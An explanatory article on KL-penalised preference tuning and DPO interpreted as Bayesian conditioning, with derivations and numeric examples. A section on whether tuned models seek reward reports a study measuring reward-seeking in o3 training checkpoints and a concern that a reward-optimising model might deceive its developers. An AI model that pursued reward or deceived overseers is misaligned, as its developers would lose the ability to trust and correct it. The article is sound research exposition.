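# KL-regularized preference tuning as Bayesian conditioning rather than goal pursuit

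## What is preference tuning with a KL penalty, and what is in dispute?

Preference tuning is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect human judgements about which of several outputs is best, then adjust the model to produce the favoured kind more often. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), increases a numerical reward for the model's outputs while penalizing departures from the model that tuning started from. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The ideal result has the same mathematical form as a belief updated on evidence by Bayes' rule. Some researchers infer that preference tuning selects behaviour the model already had rather than training it to pursue a goal.

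### Language models as probability distributions

Given the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities for its tokens. For example, if the first token of a reply has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.4 given the first, the two together have probability 0.2. A model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over sequences, which is how *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) defines it. With a prompt fixed, it is a distribution over replies. Below, π(y) is the probability that a model π gives to an output y, and the notation omits the prompt.

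In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model fits this definition if we treat each whole output as an action.

Before any tuning, developers pretrain the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of document, including abusive and mistaken ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper's system, OpenAI's InstructGPT, is an example of the full RLHF pipeline.

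### The stages of RLHF

OpenAI hired 40 contractors to label data. The contractors wrote demonstration answers for about 13,000 training prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. This stage is ordinary supervised learning, which raises the probability of the demonstrated answers.

Next came comparisons. On 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several outputs of the model from best to worst. Comparisons are easier to get right than scores; Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings on an absolute scale. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns one number, r(y). The link between that number and the human choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 as

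P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(y1)) / [exp(r(y1)) + exp(r(y2))].

Two outputs with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons. An output whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences in reward matter here, because adding the same constant to every output's reward doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

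The fitted reward is an estimate based on noisy data. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four outputs. When the researchers did this task themselves for sentiment and summarisation, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In the last stage the model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the model to score better. The quantity to maximise is

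J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π0).

E[r(y)] is the average reward of outputs drawn from the policy π. Tuning starts from the reference model π0, and the coefficient β sets how much the reward must increase to justify a given departure from π0. In practice, the code subtracts β log(π(y)/π0(y)) from each output's score, and the average amount subtracted is the KL term.

The method works well by the standard of human approval. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already used comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning to produce summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the human-written reference summaries. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

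The penalty was added for practical reasons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues list three purposes: the penalty encourages varied output, it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it supplied coherence and relevance, which they had not asked the raters to judge.

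Some closely related methods share RLHF's objective. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the penalised objectives of RLHF and RLVR differ only in the source of the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes RLHF as a type of preference fine-tuning, along with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and methods derived from it, which train on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

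### KL divergence and Bayes' rule

The KL divergence of π from π0 is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π, π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a reference model has only two possible replies, a courteous one with probability 0.2 and a curt one with probability 0.8, and a tuned model gives each 0.5. The divergence of the tuned model from the reference is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8), or about 0.22 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.19, so the order matters. A tuned model that always gave the courteous reply would have a divergence of log 5, or 1.61 nats. If a tuned model gave any probability to a reply that the reference model could never produce, the divergence would be infinite.

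Suppose the courteous reply earns a reward of 1.39 and the curt one earns nothing, with β equal to 1. Leaving the reference model unchanged yields an average reward of 0.28 and no penalty. Always giving the courteous reply yields 1.39 − 1.61 = −0.22. An even split between the two replies yields 0.69 − 0.22 = 0.47, and no other mixture does better. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy gives the courteous reply more than 99.99% of the time.

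Bayes' rule concerns a different-looking problem, how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability p(h) of a hypothesis h before the evidence comes in. The likelihood p(e | h) is the probability of the evidence e if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the posterior, the revised probability:

p(h | e) = p(e | h) p(h) / p(e).

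Suppose that one in five letters from an office is courteous, and that a courteous letter is four times as likely as a curt one to get a thank-you note. If a letter gets a thank-you note, the weights are 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for courteous and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for curt, so the posterior probability that the letter was courteous is 0.5.

That is also the mixture that maximised the penalised reward, and the agreement is general. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence that the reward supplies. In the example exp(1.39) is about 4, the same factor as in the letters. The posterior, or target distribution, is then

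π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the partition function Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is exactly the policy that maximises J. The factor exp(r(y)/β) can exceed one, which no probability can, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* accordingly calls it a pseudo-likelihood and the whole operation a generalised Bayes update.

### Which model is the prior?

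Korbak and colleagues describe the reference model, π0, as a pretrained model. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), also treats alignment as conditioning a "base, pretrained" model on evidence about human preferences. In practice, the reference model has usually already been fine-tuned on demonstrations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), in its review of the RLHF pipeline, takes the reference model to be the initial supervised fine-tuned model. Ziegler and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books for the style tasks, but started directly from the pretrained model for summarisation.

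So "reweighting the pretrained distribution" is a loose description of most RLHF. If the pretrained model is courteous 2% of the time, demonstrations raise this to 20%, and the penalised stage raises it to 50%, then the formula for π* covers only the last step, from 20% to 50%. The KL penalty doesn't limit how far the demonstrations moved the model. InstructGPT also departs from the formula because Ouyang and colleagues added a term that is not in J, which raised the probability of pretraining text to avoid lower scores on standard benchmarks.

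### Selecting behaviour or seeking reward

The dispute is over whether the tuned model pursues goals, meaning that it chooses outputs for their consequences and changes its methods when circumstances change in order to reach the same end. Two models might give identical courteous replies, one because it imitates a kind of speaker who typically replies that way, and the other because courtesy wins the rater's approval. If raters came to prefer curt replies and both models were told this, only the model seeking approval would become curt.

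On one view, tuning selects among behaviours that the model already has. Rafailov and colleagues introduce the task this way, with the example of a model trained on code by programmers of every level. The model can write both poor and excellent programs, and the developer wants to bias it towards the excellent ones, which may be rare. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and three co-authors, calls this view the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. It holds that RLHF yields a predictive model that implements some condition on the pretrained distribution, as a prompt might, and does not yield "some sort of agent". *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, presents a related view, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant may well have goals, as a character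 in a novel may, but they leave open whether there is any agency besides the character's. They also describe a stricter view, on which fine-tuning is literally conditioning in the sense used in probability theory, and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

On the other view, tuning trains a policy to get reward, and a sufficiently capable policy may come to do so on purpose. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes one way this could happen: a model that predicts human text needs some way to predict people who plan, and further training could repurpose that mechanism to choose the model's own outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for reward-seeking in checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the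 grader rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style; in the other set, the preferences were reversed. The gap between the copies' behaviour measures how much it depends on beliefs about the grader. This gap trended upward over the run, while the corresponding gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The run was meant to improve capabilities, so the result shows what reinforcement learning can do to a language model but not whether KL-penalised preference tuning has the same effect.

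These two views are not the only ones. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* presents the prediction that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake, along with the reply that reward merely "chisels" a mixture of context-dependent habits into a model. Someone who accepts that reply need not think of tuned models as Bayesian posteriors to deny that they seek reward.

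### Three claims in one

Arguments that cite Korbak and colleagues often run together three claims, which need different kinds of support.

One claim is that the policy maximising the penalised objective is the posterior π*. This is a mathematical identity and has been proved. The result is older than its application to RLHF, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces it to the literature on control as inference, which treats decision-making as probabilistic inference. The identity describes the best policy under the objective, but a real training run may stop at a different one.

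Another is a claim about which description is best. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "is not a good formal framework" for thinking about fine-tuning language models, partly because maximising reward with no penalty collapses the model onto a few sequences. Both descriptions fit the same objective, so the choice between them depends on what each explains and what it helps people do. It may also depend on one's purpose. In the discussion under *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the blog version of the paper, one commenter attributes the disagreement to whether one wants a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a probability distribution over texts.

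The last is the inference that a model tuned in this way is a conditioned predictor and does not pursue goals. Korbak and colleagues do not argue for this in the paper, but later readers draw it from their result. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, write that if the theoretical result holds in practice, RLHF with a KL penalty would be an effective way to ensure that the conditioning hypothesis is true. They add that such limiting results are only suggestive of what happens in practice, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* rates the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". Their own safety proposal depends heavily on it. If tuning yields a predictor, developers can look for a safe condition and choose a reward that selects it. Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect that changing the condition would work on an agent that optimises for reward, which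 might continue to do so, possibly by deception.

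## Why is maximising reward under a KL penalty the same as a Bayesian update?

The proof needs only the definitions of the objective J, the KL divergence and the target distribution π*. We compute the KL divergence between an arbitrary policy π and π*, and J appears in the result.

### The penalised objective as a distance

The target is π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where

Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

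is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's outputs. Substituting this formula into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(π, π*) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) Z / [π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The logarithm turns products into sums, so the expression splits into

KL(π, π*) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)) − Σ π(y) r(y)/β + log Z.

The first sum is KL(π, π0), the quantity in the penalty. The second is the average reward divided by β. Since log Z is the same for every output, averaging leaves it unchanged. Therefore

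KL(π, π*) = KL(π, π0) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z = log Z − J(π)/β,

and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π, so the only way to increase J is to bring π closer to the target π*. The divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy, and the maximum of J is β log Z.

Korbak and colleagues write that J is proportional to −KL(π, π*). Taken literally, that would make J zero at the target, but it is β log Z there. The missing constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Korbak includes it in a proof in the thesis, and Dymetman (2026) states the exact identity as a proposition in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

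The identity holds for every π, so it applies even if a neural network with a fixed architecture cannot represent π* exactly. Among the policies the network can represent, the one with the highest J has the smallest divergence KL(π, π*). Statisticians call this variational inference, which approximates a posterior that is hard to handle with the closest distribution in a more convenient family.

Calculus leads to the same target. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* sets the derivative of J to zero while requiring the probabilities to sum to one. At the solution, the net score r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)) is equal for all outputs. If one output had a higher net score than another, moving a little probability towards it would increase J. The move would also increase the charge on that output, and the process stops when the scores are level. Their common value is β log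 Z. (Solved for r(y), the same equation is the starting point of Direct Preference Optimization.)

### An example with four replies

Suppose a reference model has four possible replies to a prompt. Reply A is the most common and has a reward of 0, B and C each have a reward of 1, and D is rare but has a reward of 3. The table gives the target distribution for a strong, a moderate and a weak KL penalty.

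| Reply | Reward | Reference | Target, β = 10 | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.474 | 0.246 | 0.0003 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.314 | 0.401 | 0.010 |
| C | 1 | 0.19 | 0.199 | 0.254 | 0.006 |
| D | 3 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.099 | 0.984 |
| Average reward | | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 2.97 |
| KL from reference, in nats | | 0 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 4.46 |

For β = 1, we multiply the reference probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(3) = 20.1. This gives weights of 0.50, 0.82, 0.52 and 0.20, which sum to Z = 2.03. Dividing each weight by 2.03 gives the β = 1 column. B and C have equal rewards, so their ratio stays at 30 to 19 for every β. The ratio of D to A grows by a factor of 20, from 0.02 to about 0.4.

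The highest possible J at β = 1 is log 2.03, or 0.71. The reference model scores 0.52, and the shortfall of 0.19 equals its KL divergence from the target. A model that always gave reply D would get a reward of 3 but a KL penalty of log 100, or 4.61, for a total of −1.61. At β = 0.25 the penalty falls to 1.15, and always giving D scores 1.849, just under the optimum of 1.853.

Since the formula multiplies reference probabilities, it can't introduce an output whose reference probability is zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves a version of this for a mixture of old and new behaviour. If the two kinds of output don't overlap and each kind earns a constant reward, the target changes only their proportions, and it can't restore a kind that the reference model has lost entirely. Language models typically give every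 sequence some probability, however small, so reweighting existing outputs can make a rare reply dominant. At β = 0.25, for example, D goes from one reply in a hundred under the reference model to almost every reply.

### The same target from an "optimality" event

The derivation so far assumed the penalised objective and arrived at something that looks like a posterior. One can also begin with Bayes' rule and arrive at the objective. Let O be a variable that equals 1 if an output is "optimal" and 0 if it isn't, and define

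p(O=1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β).

With the reference model as the prior, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | O=1) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / p(O=1).

The denominator is the numerator summed over all outputs, which is Z, so the posterior is the target distribution. Korbak and colleagues set β = 1 in this derivation, because one can always divide the reward by β beforehand.

To recover the objective, start from the log probability of the event and multiply and divide by π(y), for any policy π that gives every output some probability:

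log p(O=1) = log Σ π(y) [π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].

The right-hand side is now the logarithm of an average over outputs drawn from π. Jensen's inequality applies here: because the logarithm's curve flattens as it rises, the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs. For the numbers 1 and 4, the log of the average is 0.92 and the average of the logs is 0.69. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives

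log p(O=1) ≥ Σ π(y) log[π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)] = E[r(y)]/β − KL(π, π0) = J(π)/β.

Statisticians call p(O=1) the evidence and a bound of this kind the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Maximising J maximises this bound. By the first derivation, the gap between the two sides is KL(π, π*), so the bound is exact when π = π*.

A probability can't exceed one, so exp(r(y)/β) can serve as p(O=1 | y) only if no reward is above zero. In the example, the highest reward gives exp(3), which is about 20 and too large to be a probability. We can fix this by subtracting the highest reward from all of them. The rewards become −3, −2, −2 and 0, and at β = 1 the probabilities of O=1 become 0.05, 0.14, 0.14 and 1. The target doesn't change, because subtracting a constant c multiplies both exp(r(y)/β) and Z by exp(−c/β), and the factor cancels. It also lowers J by c for every policy, so the same policy still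 maximises J. The reward must have an upper limit, which Dymetman assumes and which always exists when the number of possible replies is finite.

With the shifted rewards, one could sample exactly from the target π* without any training, by drawing replies from the reference model and keeping each with probability exp(r(y)/β). In the example, this keeps about one draw in 10 at β = 1 and one in 98 at β = 0.25. Korbak and colleagues mention the simplest form of this procedure, which discards unacceptable outputs and keeps the rest.

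### Conditioning on a yes-or-no event

In that simplest form, p(O=1 | y) is 1 for outputs that pass a check and 0 for those that fail, and the corresponding rewards are zero and minus infinity. The update is then ordinary conditioning. If an output from the reference model passes with probability p, the filtered model assigns probability π0(y)/p to each passing output and zero to each failing one.

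The KL cost of conditioning follows in one step. For every output that the filtered model can produce, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is 1/p. The divergence is the average of the log of this ratio, and averaging a constant returns the constant:

KL(filtered model, π0) = log(1/p) = −log p.

Ruling out reply A in the example means conditioning on an event of probability 0.5, which gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the prior. Conditioning on reply D gives −log 0.01, or 4.61 nats, slightly more than the target's 4.46 nats at β = 0.25. Each halving of the event's probability adds another 0.69 nats.

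No cheaper way of always passing exists. Dymetman proves that, of all the distributions that contain only passing outputs, the filtered model is the closest to the reference. For any such distribution q,

KL(q, π0) = −log p + KL(q, filtered model).

A model that always gave reply B would also avoid A, but its KL divergence would be 1.20 nats. Avoiding A requires only 0.69 of this, and the other 0.51 comes from unnecessarily dropping C and D.

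If the reward is instead 1 for passing and 0 for failing, as is common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the target still contains some failures for any positive β, and it approaches the filtered model as β shrinks. Passing with probability μ instead of p costs

μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

If the reference model passes a check half the time, raising the pass rate to 90% requires a KL divergence of 0.37 nats, about half of what always passing requires. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% takes β = 0.45 in this case, and β = 0.23 when the reference model passes a tenth of the time. The same β can therefore produce quite different pass rates, depending on how often the reference model passes.

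The 2022 paper has an error in its example of conditioning. Korbak and colleagues want a dialogue system that never curses, so they multiply π0 by an indicator b(x), which they define as 1 if the text contains a curse and 0 otherwise. That would leave a model that always curses. The indicator should be 1 for text without curses, as the sentence after the definition requires. The thesis repeats the error. If the reference model cursed in 2% of its outputs, the intended condition would give a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.02 nats, and the printed one would give 3.91.

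### Where the formula comes from

Researchers were turning decision problems into inference problems decades before RLHF. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* describes early work by Cooper and by Shachter that replaced reward with an auxiliary random variable and conditioned on the desired observations. Dayan and Hinton later proposed a related algorithm for reinforcement learning with immediate rewards.

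The KL penalty entered through control theory, the study of how to steer a system at the lowest cost. When the system is noisy, the equation for the optimal cost is usually non-linear and hard to solve. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) showed that for one class of problems, a change of variables makes the equation linear. One can then estimate the solution by simulating random paths forward in time and averaging a function of their costs, much as one could estimate Z by sampling from the reference model.

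In 2007, Todorov studied a related problem in which a controller chooses the probabilities of a system's next states and is penalised for changing them from what they would be without control. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* writes the objective as r − λ KL(π, πd), where πd is a default policy. This is the RLHF objective with πd as the reference model and λ as β. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) restated Todorov's problems as minimising a KL divergence, which made computing the best control an inference problem. Kappen's earlier method is a special case of this formulation.

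The optimality variable in its current form is best known from Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, which attaches one such variable to every time step and sets its probability to the exponential of the reward at that step. Levine admits that this may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" but justifies it by the resulting posterior, in which the probability of a sequence of states and actions is proportional to its probability under the system's dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions and notes that any other prior can be folded into the reward. In preference tuning it is more natural to keep the prior separate, because the prior is the reference model, which the penalty is meant to preserve.

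Ziegler and colleagues brought the formula into RLHF in 2019. Korbak notes that they mention the optimal policy only briefly and give no derivation or reference. The formula was standard by 2026. Dymetman credits the objective to Kappen and Todorov and applies it to automatic checks of correctness. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use the same target, writing τ instead of β, to study what models forget during tuning.

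Most of this earlier literature was about choosing actions. Kappen, Todorov and Levine used inference to work out what a controller should do, and none of them had to assume that the controller lacked an objective.

### In what sense is the update Bayesian?

Bayes' rule is usually applied to hypotheses about the world, using evidence that someone has observed. For example, the arrival of a thank-you note is evidence about whether a letter was courteous or curt. In preference tuning, the hypotheses are the outputs themselves. There is no true reply among A, B, C and D, and the "posterior" is how often the tuned model should produce each one.

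The analyst stipulates the evidence, O=1, rather than observing it. Korbak and colleagues describe it as "the assumption" that the tuned model is optimal in terms of the reward. In the thesis, Korbak rewords this to say that the model is optimal in trading off the reward against fit to the prior. Developers do use real observations, the human comparisons, but they use them earlier, to fit r. More data ordinarily make a posterior sharper. Here, if 1,000 comparisons and 100,000 comparisons led to the same fitted reward, the target would also be the same, because the developer sets the strength of the update by choosing β.

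The likelihood sometimes has a plain meaning. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r(y)) is that probability, and the target is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. This holds only for β = 1. Setting β = 0.5 squares the probability, as if two independent judges had each found the text inoffensive. A reward fitted to comparisons is harder to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with the highest reward set to zero, exp(r(y)) is the odds that a person prefers y to the best reply, rather than the probability that they approve of y.

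Statisticians call the result of this kind of update a generalised or Gibbs posterior. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) shows how to update beliefs about a quantity such as a median without modelling everything about the data. It replaces the likelihood with exp(−loss), where the loss measures how badly a candidate value fits the data. The resulting posterior minimises the expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. This sum is −J/β if the loss is −r(y)/β. The paper also proves that the penalty must be the KL divergence if updating on two pieces of data in turn is to give the same answer as updating on both together. Similarly, in preference tuning, optimising fully for one reward, and then for a second with the result as the new reference model, leads to the same target as optimising once for their sum at the same β.

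Bissiri and colleagues regard the result as a valid update of beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, accept the formula but dispute that reading. They distinguish a belief posterior, which gives the probabilities of possible states of the world given the data, from a decision posterior, which is a rule for choosing an action at random. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is an ordinary Bayesian one only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. The optimality event meets this condition because its likelihood is defined from the reward, so the algebra is Bayesian, but this does not make O=1 an observation.

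Preference tuning fits their description of a decision posterior closely. The distribution is over actions, the reference model is a default that need not express a belief, and no probability model determines β. Statisticians usually use the constant Z to compare models by how probable each made the data, but here Z can't show which of two reward models is better supported. Subtracting 3 from every reward in the example reduces Z from 2.03 to 0.10 without changing the target distribution.

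McAlinn and Takanashi derive the KL penalty from the requirement that, when a problem consists of two independent parts, the best rule for the whole should be the best rules for the parts, applied independently. Within a broad family of divergences, only KL has the additivity that this requires. For example, if the KL divergence is 0.24 nats on each of two unrelated prompts, it is 0.48 nats on the two together.

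They also point out that someone who cares only about expected utility need not choose at random, because always taking the best action does at least as well. The spread of a decision posterior must therefore come from something else, here the KL penalty. In the four-reply example, we know from the rewards that D is best, but at β = 1 the target still gives it only a 10% chance, because moving further from the reference model would increase the penalty by more than the expected reward.

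## How does Direct Preference Optimization turn the formula into a training loss?

The target distribution is hard to compute because Z is a sum over every possible reply, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 replies of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by sampling replies, scoring them and adjusting the model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead solves the formula for the reward that a given policy would be best for, and fits that reward to the human comparisons.

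### From the target distribution to a loss

Taking the logarithm of the target distribution gives

log π*(y) = log π0(y) + r(y)/β − log Z,

and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z.

Z is still unknown, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only differences in reward. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by exp(r(y1)) turns it into

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)),

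where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Both replies answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and β log Z cancels in the subtraction:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ( β log(π*(y1)/π0(y1)) − β log(π*(y2)/π0(y2)) ).

The right-hand side contains two language models and no reward model. We don't have π*, so we put the model in training, π, in its place and choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a person preferred yw (the winner) to yl (the loser), the loss for that comparison is

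L = −log σ( β log(π(yw)/π0(yw)) − β log(π(yl)/π0(yl)) ).

DPO minimises the average of L over the dataset. This is the standard loss for a two-class classifier, where the classes are "the first reply won" and "the second reply won". Rafailov and colleagues call β log(π(y)/π0(y)) the implicit reward, because it has the same role as the reward model's output in RLHF. The same cancellation works when people rank more than two replies.

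We can check this on the four-reply example. At β = 1, the target raises the probability of reply D from 0.01 to 0.0988 and lowers that of reply A from 0.50 to 0.2460. The implicit rewards are log 9.88 = 2.29 for D and log 0.492 = −0.71 for A, which differ by 3, as the true rewards do. B and C each have an implicit reward of 0.29. All four implicit rewards are lower than the true rewards by log Z = 0.71, the constant that cancelled.

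Before training, π equals π0, so every implicit reward is zero. The model then predicts that each reply wins half the time, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. At the target, it predicts that D beats A 95% of the time, and the average loss on that pair is 0.19. The loss can't fall further because people choose A in the other 5% of cases.

### What a training step does

Writing r̂(y) for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss for one comparison is

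∇L = −β σ(r̂(yl) − r̂(yw)) [∇ log π(yw) − ∇ log π(yl)].

A training step moves the parameters opposite to the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the log probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other reply. The factor σ(r̂(yl) − r̂(yw)) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong outcome, so the comparisons it predicts worst have the most influence. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training. It falls to 0.047 if the implicit rewards favour the preferred reply by 3, and rises to 0.953 if they favour the other reply by 3.

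This weighting makes training stop at the target. Out of 1,000 comparisons between D and A, people choose D about 953 times and A about 47 times. At the target, each choice of D has a weight of 0.047 and each choice of A has a weight of 0.953, so the total push toward D equals the total push toward A. Without the weighting, the push toward D would remain larger, and the model would move away from A indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues found that an unweighted version could make a language model degenerate.

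### Every policy is the best one for some reward

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the target distribution. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by some f(x) that depends only on the prompt x, and they prove that equivalent rewards have the same best policy.

The main theorem of "Direct Preference Optimization" is that, if the reference model gives every reply nonzero probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π(y)/π0(y)). That member is r(y) − β log Z, whose partition function is 1. DPO therefore loses no generality by using a language model in place of a reward model, because every pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows has a matching policy.

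Conversely, any policy that gives every reply some probability is the target distribution for its own implicit reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues use this in a proof in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), where they note that the map from rewards to best policies reaches every policy. We can therefore write any such model as the reference model reweighted by an exponentiated reward, however it came about and whatever it is doing, so we can't learn how a model works from the form of that expression alone.

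### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. They trained GPT-2-large, already fine-tuned on film reviews, to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and was also used to label the better continuation in each training pair. The researchers did 22 training runs with several methods, varying how close each method kept the model to the reference. For DPO they used β values from 0.05 to 5. For proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF, they set target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12.

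In the sentiment test, average reward and KL divergence from the reference model were measured every 100 training steps and plotted against each other. The target distributions for different values of β trace the upper edge of such a plot, since no policy can get more reward at the same divergence. DPO got the highest reward at every KL value, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores. Since the two methods have the same objective, PPO must not have reached the optimum in these runs.

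The other tests used real preferences, and GPT-4 judged the results. On Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. In direct comparisons, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When the same models summarised news articles, which they had not trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

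For dialogue, the researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on a dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. DPO produced better replies than the preferred ones in the dataset, and did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The test is weaker evidence about PPO. The only PPO-trained model the researchers tried did no better than untuned Pythia, so they used the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO. None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters.

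### What DPO adds to the Bayesian argument

DPO reaches the target distribution using an ordinary classification loss. One explanation of how a model might come to seek reward is that it tries various outputs, training strengthens whatever scored well, and the model eventually learns to aim at the score. DPO on a fixed set of pairs lacks this cycle, because the model generates no text during training and nothing scores its outputs. It looks much more like fitting a statistical model to data, which is also how the Bayesian description presents RLHF.

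DPO still has the same optimum as RLHF. The derivation starts from the policy that maximises J, and the loss is lowest when the model equals that policy. If human raters favour flattery, and the best policy under the fitted reward therefore flatters, then so does the DPO optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that even when human choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's best policy is the RLHF policy for whichever reward fits the choices best, provided that a best fit exists. The success of DPO is therefore evidence only that one can reach a reward-maximising distribution without reinforcement learning.

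Only the offline version of DPO avoids sampling. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) study online versions, in which the model in training generates the pairs and a trained preference model judges them. This brings back the cycle of attempts and judgements but keeps the classification loss. They prove that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, online DPO can still settle at the RLHF solution. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes online training among the main lines of work on the method.

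### When one reply always wins

The derivation assumes that rewards are finite. If people always prefer one reply to another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, because no finite difference gives a win probability of exactly 1. Dividing that difference by β leaves it infinite, so the target gives the losing reply a probability of zero whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more predictable and disappears when they are certain.

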